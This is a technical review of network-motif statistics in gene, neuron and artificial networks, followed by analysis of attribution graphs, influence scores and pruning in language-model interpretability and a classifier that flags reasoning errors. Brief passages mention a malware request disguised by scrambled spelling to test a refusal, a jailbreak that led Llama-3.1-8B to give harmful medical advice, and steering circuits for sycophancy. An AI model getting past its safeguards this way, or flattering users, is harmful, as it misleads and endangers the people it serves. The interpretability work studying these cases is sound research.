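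| Network | Feed-forward loops | In rewired graphs | z | Bi-fans | In rewired graphs | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |

A four-node pattern can be common just because it contains a common three-node pattern. To avoid counting such patterns as motifs for that reason alone, Milo and colleagues gave the rewired graphs the same number of each three-node pattern as the real network, as their supplementary material describes. A motif also had to occur over 10% more often than expected by chance, and in at least four places that shared no nodes.

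Milo and colleagues suggested that gene and neuron networks share motifs because both carry information from sensors to effectors, such as muscles. They proposed that a feed-forward loop could filter out brief signals. Suppose Z switches on only when both X and Y are active, and Y builds up slowly after X appears. A short burst of X ends before Y has built up, so Z stays off. A lasting signal turns Z on, and Z turns off as soon as X disappears.

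### Motifs without selection

A high z-score shows that a network differs from its rewired versions, but not why. *Comment on "Network Motifs"* (Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that neurons in *C. elegans* mostly connect to nearby neurons. Rewiring ignores distance, so it destroys this local clustering.

They placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid and connected them at random, with closer nodes more likely to be connected. The procedure did not favour any pattern for its function. Yet the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the diamond, all motifs in the worm, had z-scores above 2 when compared with 2,000 rewired graphs.

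They also generated networks by preferential attachment. When edges ran from older nodes to newer ones, feed-forward loops were always significantly more common than in rewired graphs. When edges had random directions, the loops were significantly rarer. Natural selection played no part in generating these networks, so a significant z-score alone is not evidence that evolution favoured or opposed the loop.

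Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science*. The grid model shows that distance can create these motifs, but not that distance accounts for the worm's full excess of them. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues did not intend the grid as a realistic model of the worm.

Comparing feed-forward loops with feedback loops (X→Y, Y→Z, Z→X) could test the spatial explanation. Three edges joining three nodes can point in eight combinations of directions, six of which form a feed-forward loop and two a feedback loop. If direction doesn't depend on position, distance should increase the counts of both patterns by the same percentage. Milo and colleagues listed only the feed-forward loop as a motif in the worm, but feedback loops could have had the same percentage excess and missed their cutoff. The worm had only 39% more feed-forward loops than its rewired versions, and the same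 excess in a pattern a third as common would have a z-score of only about 2. The number of feedback loops in the worm would therefore be more informative than the list of motifs.

### Different null models, different motifs

Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, tested how much the choice of null model matters. They generated random graphs without real motifs from four models. Each model fixed either the number of edges or every node's degrees, and two of them also fixed the number of two-way connections. The standard test found almost no motifs when its null model matched the one that generated the graph, but it found false motifs when the null model was wrong, even with a strict correction for testing more than 9,000 patterns.

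Their alternative measures how many bits it takes to describe a graph. Replacing each occurrence of a pattern with a single node shortens the description if the pattern recurs often enough to save more bits than its definition takes. The method compares descriptions with and without motifs and keeps the shortest. It found no motifs in any of eight wiring diagrams of the worm's head, which had 187 to 222 neurons each, but it did find them in a 309-neuron diagram of the worm's nervous system, where they saved 286 bits.

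This method reduces the risk of choosing a poor null model, but it includes only four, and none of them accounts for distance. The motifs it found most often across several animals were groups of three or five neurons with every possible connection, which local clustering could also produce. The worm's nervous system may therefore have motifs because nearby neurons are more likely to connect, as Artzy-Randrup and colleagues argued.

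Motif findings can also depend on information attached to the nodes. In *Colored motifs reveal computational building blocks in the C. elegans brain*, Qian, Hintze and Adami (2010) labelled 279 of the worm's neurons as sensory neurons, motor neurons or interneurons, which connect other neurons. Their null model kept the wiring and shuffled the labels. An unlabelled chain of three neurons had not been a motif in earlier work, but the chain from a sensory neuron through an interneuron to a motor neuron was the most over-represented labelled three-node pattern. They took this to confirm that the worm's wiring has three layers. The chain's high score therefore reflects how the whole network is organized, as well as what happens in each group of three neurons.

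### One pattern, several functions

Even a well-established motif may not have a fixed function. In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) simulated versions of the bi-fan in gene regulation. In one simulation, they switched on one input for 3,600 seconds and then replaced it with the other. Two versions of the motif given these same inputs reached significantly different peak levels of gene expression.

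The feed-forward loop can also serve different functions. According to IEEE's overview *Network motifs*, it can filter out brief signals when its two paths have the same effect on the target. When one path activates the target and the other represses it, the loop produces a pulse and can speed up the response.

The same is true of artificial neurons. Suppose the inputs X and Y of a bi-fan are each 0 or 1, and each output neuron replaces negative sums with zero. If the sum for output neuron Z is X + Y − 1, Z is active only when both inputs are 1. If the sum is X − Y, Z is active only when X is 1 and Y is 0. The graph is the same in both cases, and only the sign of one weight and a constant differ, so a motif count that ignores signs and constants cannot distinguish them.

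Some biological explanations also depend on time. A feed-forward loop filters brief signals because Y responds slowly. An ordinary image classifier processes each input once, with no slow build-up, so a feed-forward loop in its graph could not filter brief signals this way.

### Layers create bi-fans

Artificial networks have an even stronger constraint than distance. In a simple layered network, edges run only from one layer to the next. In a feed-forward loop, X connects to Y, and both connect to Z. If X is in layer 1, Y must be in layer 2 and Z in layer 3, so the edge from X to Z would have to skip a layer. Such a network therefore cannot contain a feed-forward loop, whatever it has learned. Only three of the 13 possible three-node patterns can occur, and only 10 of the 199 four-node patterns. Eight of those 10 have three edges, the minimum needed to connect four nodes. The other two are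 the bi-fan and the diamond.

Bi-fans, meanwhile, are common by chance. Suppose two layers have 100 nodes each, and each possible edge between them exists with a probability of 0.1. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of nodes in each layer. Any pair in the first layer and any pair in the second form a bi-fan if all four edges between them exist, so the expected number is

4,950² × 0.1⁴ ≈ 2,450

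If the same 1,000 edges could join any of the 200 nodes in either direction, the expected number of bi-fans would be about 155. Compared with this null model, a random layered network would have a bi-fan z-score of about 150.

Preserving the number of incoming and outgoing edges at every node fixes the problem for two layers, because nodes in the first layer still only send edges and nodes in the second only receive them. It fails for three layers because rewiring can swap the targets of an edge from layer 1 to layer 2 and an edge from layer 2 to layer 3, which creates one edge that skips layer 2 and another that stays within it.

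| Random graph | Edges | Expected bi-fans | Expected feed-forward loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 nodes | 1,000 | 2,450 | 0 |
| Same edges anywhere among 200 nodes | 1,000 | 155 | 125 |
| Three layers of 100 nodes | 2,000 | 4,900 | 0 |
| Three layers, rewired with the same degrees but no layers | 2,000 | about 2,400 | about 490 |

A researcher who used the last row as the null model for the third row would report that the network has more bi-fans and fewer feed-forward loops than expected by chance. Any random network with this architecture would give the same two results.

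Transformer graphs can contain many feed-forward loops by chance, because their edges can skip layers. For example, if three layers had 100 nodes each, and each node connected independently to every node in later layers with probability 0.1, we would expect about 1,000 feed-forward loops.

The random graph model in Birmelé's *Detecting Local Network Motifs* (2010) can include the network's layered architecture. It assigns each node to a class, and the probability of an edge depends only on the classes of its two nodes. If each layer is a class and only edges between adjacent layers have a probability above zero, every random graph has the same layered structure. A stricter alternative rewires the edges between each pair of adjacent layers separately, which also preserves every node's degrees.

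### Motifs before training

Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for motifs in a small classifier with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons. They trained it on two artificial data sets, one with a branching hierarchy and one with separate clusters, and set the initial weights in three different ways. The trained classifier made no errors on the training data. They then deleted the weights closest to zero and analysed the remaining graph with FANMOD, a standard program for finding motifs.

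Their null model consisted of randomized graphs that preserved "local properties" of the original. The paper does not say whether these graphs also preserved the layers. If they did not, the calculation above predicts an excess of bi-fans even in an untrained network.

The two most significant four-node patterns were the same under all three initial settings. Zambra and colleagues call them the diamond and the bi-parallel, but these are usually two names for the same pattern. The second is probably the bi-fan, the only other closed shape this architecture allows. Zambra and colleagues noted that the same motifs are common in the signalling networks of living cells and suggested that both kinds of network may process information in similar ways. However, signalling networks also have layers, which could explain the resemblance without any shared computation.

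The untrained networks are the most useful control in the study. Under two of the three initial settings, the same two patterns already stood out before training, when the weights were random. Training was also faster under those settings, so Zambra and colleagues suggest that these patterns help the network learn faster. But they acknowledge that the architecture may have produced the patterns through "combinatorial bias".

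The cutoff could also contribute. Xavier, one of the two settings, gives larger initial weights to layers with fewer neurons. In this network, the initial weights in the last step vary almost twice as much as those in the first. A cutoff based on the untrained weights alone would keep roughly 21% of the weights in the first step and 52% in the last, so the graph would be denser in its last step even before training.

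Patterns of six neurons differed more between data sets and initial settings. They could be a better sign of what the network learned, but the team could not tell whether the differences reflected the data or random variation in training. Training many networks with different random seeds on each data set would separate the two.

### Motifs that only measure degree

Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, used a null model that respects layers. They trained 350 networks to control a simulated hawkmoth's flight, then repeatedly removed small weights and retrained until 98% of the weights were gone. They compared each network with 1,000 random ones that had the same layers and the same number of edges between layers.

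At 98% sparsity, the average z-score of nearly every pattern was above 10 or below −10. Chains of three or four neurons were rarer than expected by chance, while all other patterns were more common. Bi-fans levelled off at a z-score of about 20. The 350 networks began with different random weights but ended with similar scores, and Zahn and colleagues concluded that training gives networks a characteristic set of motifs.

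Their null model preserved the number of edges in each layer but not the degree of each neuron. For five of the eight patterns, the count depends on nothing but degrees. A neuron with k incoming edges is the end point of k(k − 1)/2 "converging" patterns, in which two neurons connect to a third, wherever those edges come from. The same applies to diverging patterns, to the versions of both with one more neuron, and to three-neuron chains, whose number is

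Σ (incoming edges × outgoing edges)

with the sum running over all neurons. Rewiring that preserved degrees would leave these five counts exactly the same, so the z-score would be zero divided by zero. The reported scores therefore show that degrees were more uneven than in a random network. The shortage of chains shows that neurons with many incoming edges tended to have few outgoing ones. This could be a real effect of training, or pruning may have left behind neurons that receive edges but no longer send any.

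Uneven degrees can also create bi-fans. Suppose pruning disconnects half the neurons in each layer of the earlier example but leaves 1,000 edges among the rest. The probability of an edge between two remaining neurons rises to 0.4, and the expected number of bi-fans rises from 2,450 to about 38,400, even though the remaining edges are random.

At least one of the published counts also seems to be wrong. The paper reports 64,249 converging patterns with two inputs and 64,182 with three in the same network. Under the paper's counting rules, a network would need at least 32,000 edges to produce both counts. A network with these layer sizes has about 330,500 weights before pruning and only about 6,600 after 98% are removed.

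The similarity between the 350 networks does show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky starting point. But all of them had the same architecture, task and pruning method, so any of these could be the cause. Zahn and colleagues left the link between motifs and function to future work and proposed comparing different pruning methods. Training the same architecture on a different task would show whether the task matters.

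### Graphs of tokens

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) uses the word "motif" differently. It builds a separate graph for each of 2,048 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. The nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near places where the feature is strongly active. An edge joins two tokens if they appear together near those places at least three times. The graph describes the text around a feature's activations and contains no connections between parts of the model.

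The team sorted the features into 10 clusters by the similarity of their graphs and called the clusters (for example, punctuation features or code features) motifs. They did not compare the graphs with random ones or compute z-scores, so these are not motifs in Milo and colleagues' sense.

They evaluated the clusters by purity, the share of features with their cluster's most common label. The labels describe a feature's tokens as mostly symbols, mostly letters, mostly numbers or a mixture.

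| How features were clustered | Overall purity |
|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 |
| Directions of the features in the model | 0.754 |
| Token frequencies | 0.854 |

When the team clustered features by direction, symbols were the most common label in every cluster. Overall purity therefore equals the share of features labelled as symbols, so that share must be 75.4%. Putting all 2,048 features into a single cluster would give the same score. The token graphs raised purity by 0.006, or about 12 features, and the entire gain came from one cluster of 161 features in which letters narrowly outnumbered symbols.

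That cluster disappeared when the team removed the edges, so the graphs' structure affects the result. But counting tokens worked much better, and shuffling the node labels slightly raised purity. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues describe the graphs as a complement to token counts and make no claim about mechanisms. A suitable null model would shuffle tokens between the passages around a feature's activations while preserving how often each token occurs. This would show whether the graphs contain anything beyond token frequencies.

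### From a pattern to a computation

None of these three studies removed a motif from its network and measured the effect. Their results therefore don't show what the motifs do, and they give no basis for judging whether a model is safe.

To argue that a motif performs a computation, a researcher would first compare the trained network with a null model that preserves the layers and every node's degrees, and with an untrained network given the same cutoff. If the motif is still unusually common, training probably had something to do with it. The researcher would then need to use the signs and sizes of the weights to predict what the motif computes. For a bi-fan, the prediction might be that one output responds only when both inputs are active.

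Researchers can rewire a trained artificial network and run it again, which is nearly impossible in a worm. They could swap edges to remove the motif while keeping every neuron's degrees unchanged, then compare the damage with that from an equal number of swaps elsewhere, matched for layer and weight size. If the motif matters as a pattern, removing it should do more damage than the other swaps, and the damage should appear on the inputs predicted to need the pattern.

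The evidence that a motif has a particular function would be stronger if it held across many networks. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested checking whether the same motif controls the same function in different organisms. The equivalent for neural networks is to train many of them on several tasks and test whether a motif performs the same operation wherever a task requires it. Zahn and colleagues used 350 networks but only one task.

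However, Milo and colleagues noted that their method would miss patterns that are important but not unusually common. A model may contain only one copy of a circuit it needs. Counting patterns won't reveal that circuit, so researchers have to trace it from the behaviour it produces.

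## Attribution graphs and their influence scores

An attribution graph is one way to trace the circuit behind a model's behaviour on a single prompt. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model predicts "basketball", and the graph estimates which features contributed to that prediction and which earlier features activated them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that most later work uses. A raw graph can have millions of edges, so they rank its nodes by an influence score and discard the low-ranking ones. The score is a centrality measure, and discarding nodes affects which of the remaining ones look like hubs.

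### Building the graph

The method first replaces the model's MLP blocks with features. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder to do this. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate estimates of those outputs and penalizes active features. In the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features are active per token.

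This "replacement model", which uses the transcoder in place of every MLP block, predicted the same next token as the original model on only about 50% of test prompts. The team therefore builds a closer copy for each prompt. The copy adds back the transcoder's errors as fixed values. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the numbers the model uses to rescale its residual stream. On that one prompt, the copy's output matches the original model's exactly.

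Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input. The weight covers every route that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The other nodes are the input tokens, the likely output tokens and the transcoder's errors. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released an open-source version that computes all of a node's incoming edges in one backward pass and works on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

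The simplifications leave gaps. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show why an attention head attended to the earlier "Sally", which is the interesting part of how an induction head works. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace what led the model to refuse. The graph also omits features that other features have switched off.

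### Influence as a sum over paths

To compute influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, with targets as rows and sources as columns, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A contains the one-step paths, A² the two-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Because edges only run forwards, the sum ends after a limited number of steps. A node's influence is its entry in the output token's row of B. With several possible output tokens, it is the average over their rows, weighted by their probabilities. (The paper's pseudocode multiplies B from the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero.)

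For example, suppose an input token T activates features F and G, F also activates G, and both contribute to an output O.

| Edge | Weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|
| T to F | 2 | 1.0 |
| T to G | 1 | 0.5 |
| F to G | 1 | 0.5 |
| F to O | 2 | 0.4 |
| G to O | 3 | 0.6 |

| Node | One-step paths to O | Two-step paths | Three-step paths | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
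| F | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| G | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

G has the stronger direct edge to the output, but F has more influence because it also acts through G. All the edges here are positive, so a node's influence equals the share of the output that depends on it. Removing F takes away its direct contribution of 2 and halves G's contribution of 3, so the output falls from 5 to 1.5, a loss of 70%.

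Like Katz centrality, influence sums over paths of every length, but it gives a starting score only to the output tokens and works backwards from them. It also doesn't discount longer paths (α = 1), and the sum stays finite because the graph has no loops. A node's influence is also the probability that a random walker visits it, if the walker starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share.

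Influence depends on where a node is in the model. Input tokens accumulate influence from every path that reaches them, while a feature in the last layer can connect to the output only through a direct edge. A fair comparison between features should hold layer and token position fixed.

### What absolute values hide

Now suppose T activates F and G equally, with edges of 1, but F adds 0.5 to the output and G subtracts 0.5. The two paths from T cancel. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values, so the table shows both methods.

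| Node | Change in output if removed | Influence, absolute values | Influence, negative edges set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| G | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

T gets the highest possible score either way, even though removing it changes nothing. Absolute values also give F and G the same score, even though one supports the output and the other opposes it.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) often found such pairs in real graphs, with neurons that had similar inputs and opposite effects on the output. A signed sum over paths would correctly give T a score of zero on this prompt, but the two paths might not cancel on another prompt, so T could still be worth studying. Reporting both versions of the score would show which high-influence nodes rank highly because of effects that cancel.

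### Pruning and its two scores

Ameisen and colleagues keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges that make up about 98% of the total score. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, keeping 80% left 55, and keeping 70% left 27.

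Two scores measure how much of the graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to input tokens rather than to errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, with each node weighted by its influence.

In the first four-node example, suppose an error node supplied the input that G received directly from T. The error node's influence would be 0.3 and T's 0.7, so the replacement score would be 0.7. Errors would supply half of G's input and none of F's or O's. If O has a weight of 1, the completeness score is (0.7 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 2.3, or 0.87. Completeness is higher because it counts nodes that the graph explains, even if a path later reaches an error. After pruning, discarded nodes also count as errors, so the acronym graph's completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with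 27.

Both scores come from the graph alone, without any intervention. The "Aunt Sally" graph could score well on both and still leave out the induction head's search.

The thresholds also determine which edges remain. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned each graph with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. Of the edges that appeared in at least one of two prunings of the same graph, on average 33% appeared in both for Gemma-2-2B and 35% for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose the combinations to differ, so prunings with more similar thresholds would share more edges. Even so, a node's degree in a single pruned graph is weak evidence that it is a hub.

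Features just below the cutoff can matter in combination with top features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, ranked features by a different, gradient-based score, then moved features near the cutoff up the list if they had a larger effect together with top features than their separate effects would predict. With 50 features per prompt on a task about completing sentences with names, this lowered the divergence from the full model's predictions from 1.33 to 1.22 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.91 to 0.82 for Gemma-2-2B. The advantage disappeared with 200 features.

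### Does influence predict the effect of ablation?

In the Michael Jordan graph, one path runs through features for sport and another through features for Jordan. Suppressing either group greatly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected from the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. Influence predicted an ablation's effect on the output better than direct edges or activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72. This is good evidence that influence helps in choosing what to ablate.

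The tests were easier to pass than ordinary ablation, though. The team kept attention patterns fixed, so it could not detect effects that work by changing where the model attends. It also acknowledges that its procedure nearly guarantees a direct effect along an edge, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. When the team perturbed both the original model and the copy, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged over further layers. In the case studies, the team usually set features to the negative of their original values instead of to zero, and often used the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

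Parekh's results give less support to influence scores. For each of 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of selected nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Replacing nodes from edges that survived all the threshold combinations moved it by 19.4. Replacing the same number of random nodes moved it by 6.8, and replacing nodes with influence matched to the first group moved it by only 1.6. Replacing every node from all the pruned graphs moved it by 34.2. Stability across thresholds seems to add information that influence lacks. Oddly, the influence-matched nodes had less effect than random ones, and the paper doesn't explain why.

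### When the active features change

An attribution graph covers only the features that were active before an intervention, but removing a feature can activate others. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in TopK sparse autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder scores every feature, keeps the k highest positive scores as activations and sets the rest to zero. Most of the public autoencoders in the study keep 16 of 32,768 features.

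Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an ablation in the previous layer raises the third score to 3.1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the third feature's activation rises from 0 to 3.1 and the second feature's drops from 3.0 to 0. An attribution graph predicts no change in either activation because it keeps the original selection.

Li zeroed one feature at a time in five public pairs of autoencoders from adjacent layers. This changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

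Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, then selects the top k again. The error is the size of the prediction's mistake divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739 with the usual graph and 0.121 with the margin graph. The advantage can disappear when many features change at once. When Li removed all 16 selected features in this pair of layers, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the usual graph's 0.631.

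Better predictions of features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model and tested how well they forecast the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the usual one. The margin graph did worse than simply predicting no change, which gave an error of 0.237.

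Li traced this to the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When features switch on and off, the change they imply is 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's actual change, and a shift in the unreconstructed part cancels the excess. The test held that part fixed. Much of the switching therefore seems to reflect how the autoencoder describes the model rather than what the model does, so a feature might gain or lose edges in the graph while the model's computation barely changes.

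These numbers may not apply to Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, because Li tested small models and no transcoders. In their transcoder, each feature has its own threshold, so features don't compete for a fixed number of places, although an activation still jumps when it crosses the threshold. In a pair of autoencoders without such jumps, the usual graph's median error was only 0.075. Someone who needs the effect of a particular ablation can also rerun the model. For 48 ablations at one position, this took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

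### Different training seeds

Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds learn different features, so their graphs have different nodes. To compare such graphs, Li rewrote each feature from one seed as a combination of a few features from another, then scored how much of the first graph this reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it.

| Part of the first graph | Features allowed from the second seed | Score |
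|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | At most one match per feature | 0.22 |
| Whole graph | Combinations of features | 0.57 |
| Selected features | Combinations of any features | 0.85 |
| Selected features | Combinations of selected features only | 0.47 |

The last two rows differ because some of the matching features in the second autoencoder fall just below its cutoff. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random 10%.

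Overall effects are therefore much more similar between the two seeds than individual features are. This is a problem for hub claims, which concern individual nodes. A hub in one dictionary may correspond to several moderately connected features in another, and Li found an adequate single-feature match for only 20% of features. Kendiukhov's largest Geneformer hub also changed with the dictionary. Li did not compare degree or influence rankings between seeds, which would test hub claims directly.

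Changing the example prompts is a milder test than changing the dictionary. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits for toxic text and for sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B from two random draws of examples. The two draws shared 77% of all edges found for toxic text and 58% for sycophancy. The steering directions derived from these circuits were much more stable, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The method averages over many features, so it can tolerate changes in individual edges. Using a hub to control a model therefore calls for a separate test of how stable the steering direction is.

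### Tracing backwards from one output

Tracing paths from a few starting points can create false hubs, as it did in early maps of Internet routers.

For example, a random graph of 100,000 nodes, each with exactly 100 edges, has 5 million edges. Tracing one shortest path from a single source to every other node gives a tree of 99,999 edges, only 2% of the total.

| Distance from source | Nodes (about) | Real edges per node | Visible edges per node (about) |
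|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 2 | 9,400 | 100 | 11 |
| 3 | 90,500 | 100 | 1 |

The map shows about a hundred large hubs, and the vast majority of nodes have one edge, although no node is special. Nodes near the source look like hubs because many paths from the source pass through them.

Attribution graphs don't have this problem before pruning, because the method computes all of a node's incoming edges, not just those on a shortest path. But for long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes compute incoming edges only for the nodes with the most influence so far. The other nodes then appear to have no incoming edges, like the parts of the Internet that no traced path reached.

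Pruning has a similar effect. Suppose two features each have 100 equal incoming edges, so each edge supplies 1% of the input. If one feature has an influence of 0.5 and the other 0.05, each edge into the first scores 0.005 and each edge into the second scores 0.0005. A cutoff of 0.001 keeps all 100 edges of the first feature and none of the second's. The two features then differ in degree only because they differ in influence.

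This is appropriate for studying what contributed to one output, since features with little influence on that output are irrelevant. But it biases claims that a node is a hub of the model, because features that matter for other outputs had little chance of surviving pruning. A suitable null model would shuffle each node's incoming weights among the earlier nodes, recompute influence and prune with the same thresholds. If the shuffled graphs had equally large hubs, the procedure would be enough to explain the original hubs.

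### Automatic labels

Even a pruned graph can take a person one or two hours to interpret, mostly because they have to group related features into supernodes. A supernode's size affects how important it looks. In the acronym graph, the supernode for "the second letter is A" had one feature, while the one for "the first letter is D" had six. Ameisen and colleagues note that inhibiting the smaller supernode at the usual strength had only a minor effect, partly because it had only one feature.

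The simplest way to automate the grouping is to give another language model a description of each feature and ask it to form the groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried this on 100 questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found a group for the intermediate step (Texas in this example) in 97 of them, and suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer. Each graph cost between 3 and 61 cents. But the language model was not shown the edges, so sensible labels are no evidence that the edges are right.

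Arora and colleagues' method does use the direction of effects. It groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and push the same outputs in the same direction. In a test with 16 groups, 0.1% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods. The method also found groups that influence whether Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful medical advice after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass its safeguards.

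*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) grouped features by their responses to a few related prompts, and compared choosing features by group with choosing them by influence. For 49 states other than Texas, the paper tried to change the answer to the capital-city question to Austin by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the paper's groups and for 38 with human-labelled groups. Choosing features by influence alone worked for at most 6, although the features amplified this way had more total influence. Random features never worked.

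This result is consistent with the ablation tests. A feature for "this is a question about capitals" could have high influence for every state, and removing it could ruin the answer, but the feature can't determine which capital the model names.

### What a high score supports

A high influence score means that, for one prompt and with attention fixed, a large share of the absolute weight leading to one output passes through the feature. This makes the feature a good candidate for ablation. The score doesn't show that the feature raises the output, that removing the feature would change anything, or that the feature controls which answer the model gives.

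A high degree in a pruned graph supports weaker conclusions, because which edges survive depends on the pruning thresholds and on the influence of the nodes they lead to. Before pruning, weighted incoming degree is uninformative because normalization sets it to 1 for every node that receives input.

A researcher should call a feature a hub of the model only if it, or a matching combination of features, ranks highly across many prompts, thresholds and training seeds. Ablating it while letting attention change should also do more damage than ablating equally active features at the same layer and token position. Forecasting a model's mistakes from the shape of its attribution graph requires less evidence.

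## Predicting reasoning errors from graph structure

If mistakes give attribution graphs an unusual shape, a classifier can learn to recognize that shape from labelled examples and warn that a model has made a mistake without identifying which features caused it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested this idea at Meta in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026). Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), checks chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer.

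### From a reasoning step to a risk score

The team trained a transcoder for each MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then had the model solve three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions (combinations of True and False), arithmetic expressions with 3 to 10 operators, and school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They labelled each step as correct or incorrect and discarded everything after the first incorrect step, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

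For each step, they built an attribution graph, kept the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence, and computed three families of statistics from the pruned graph.

| Family | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Global | Number of active features, number of nodes left after pruning, probability of the top predicted token, entropy of the predictions |
| Node | Mean, maximum and spread of activations, influence scores, number of features in each layer |
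| Topological | Number and weight of edges, density, degree and betweenness centrality, number of separate pieces, path lengths |

A gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns these statistics into a risk score. The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen incorrect step gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

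| Task | Steps | Incorrect | Best baseline | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 |

CRV beat all ten baselines on every task, by a large margin on arithmetic. The Boolean score is less certain, with a standard error of about 4 points, because the test set (a random 20% of the steps) contains only about 50 errors.

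The baselines were also at a disadvantage. Eight of them, including the strongest on each task, use fixed formulas and learn nothing from labelled errors. The other two are probes trained on the model's average activity during a step, and they scored only 53 to 56. On Boolean problems and GSM8K, both probes worked best on layer 0, which represents the tokens before the model has done any computation. Because their best results on those tasks didn't draw on the model's reasoning, the probes are weak baselines for a method that analyses it.

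### How much of the signal is topology?

Zhao and colleagues removed one family of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic.

| Statistics used | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.1% |
| Without topological | 90.89 | 39.2% |
| Without global | 89.62 | 44.5% |
| Without node | 88.31 | 49.1% |

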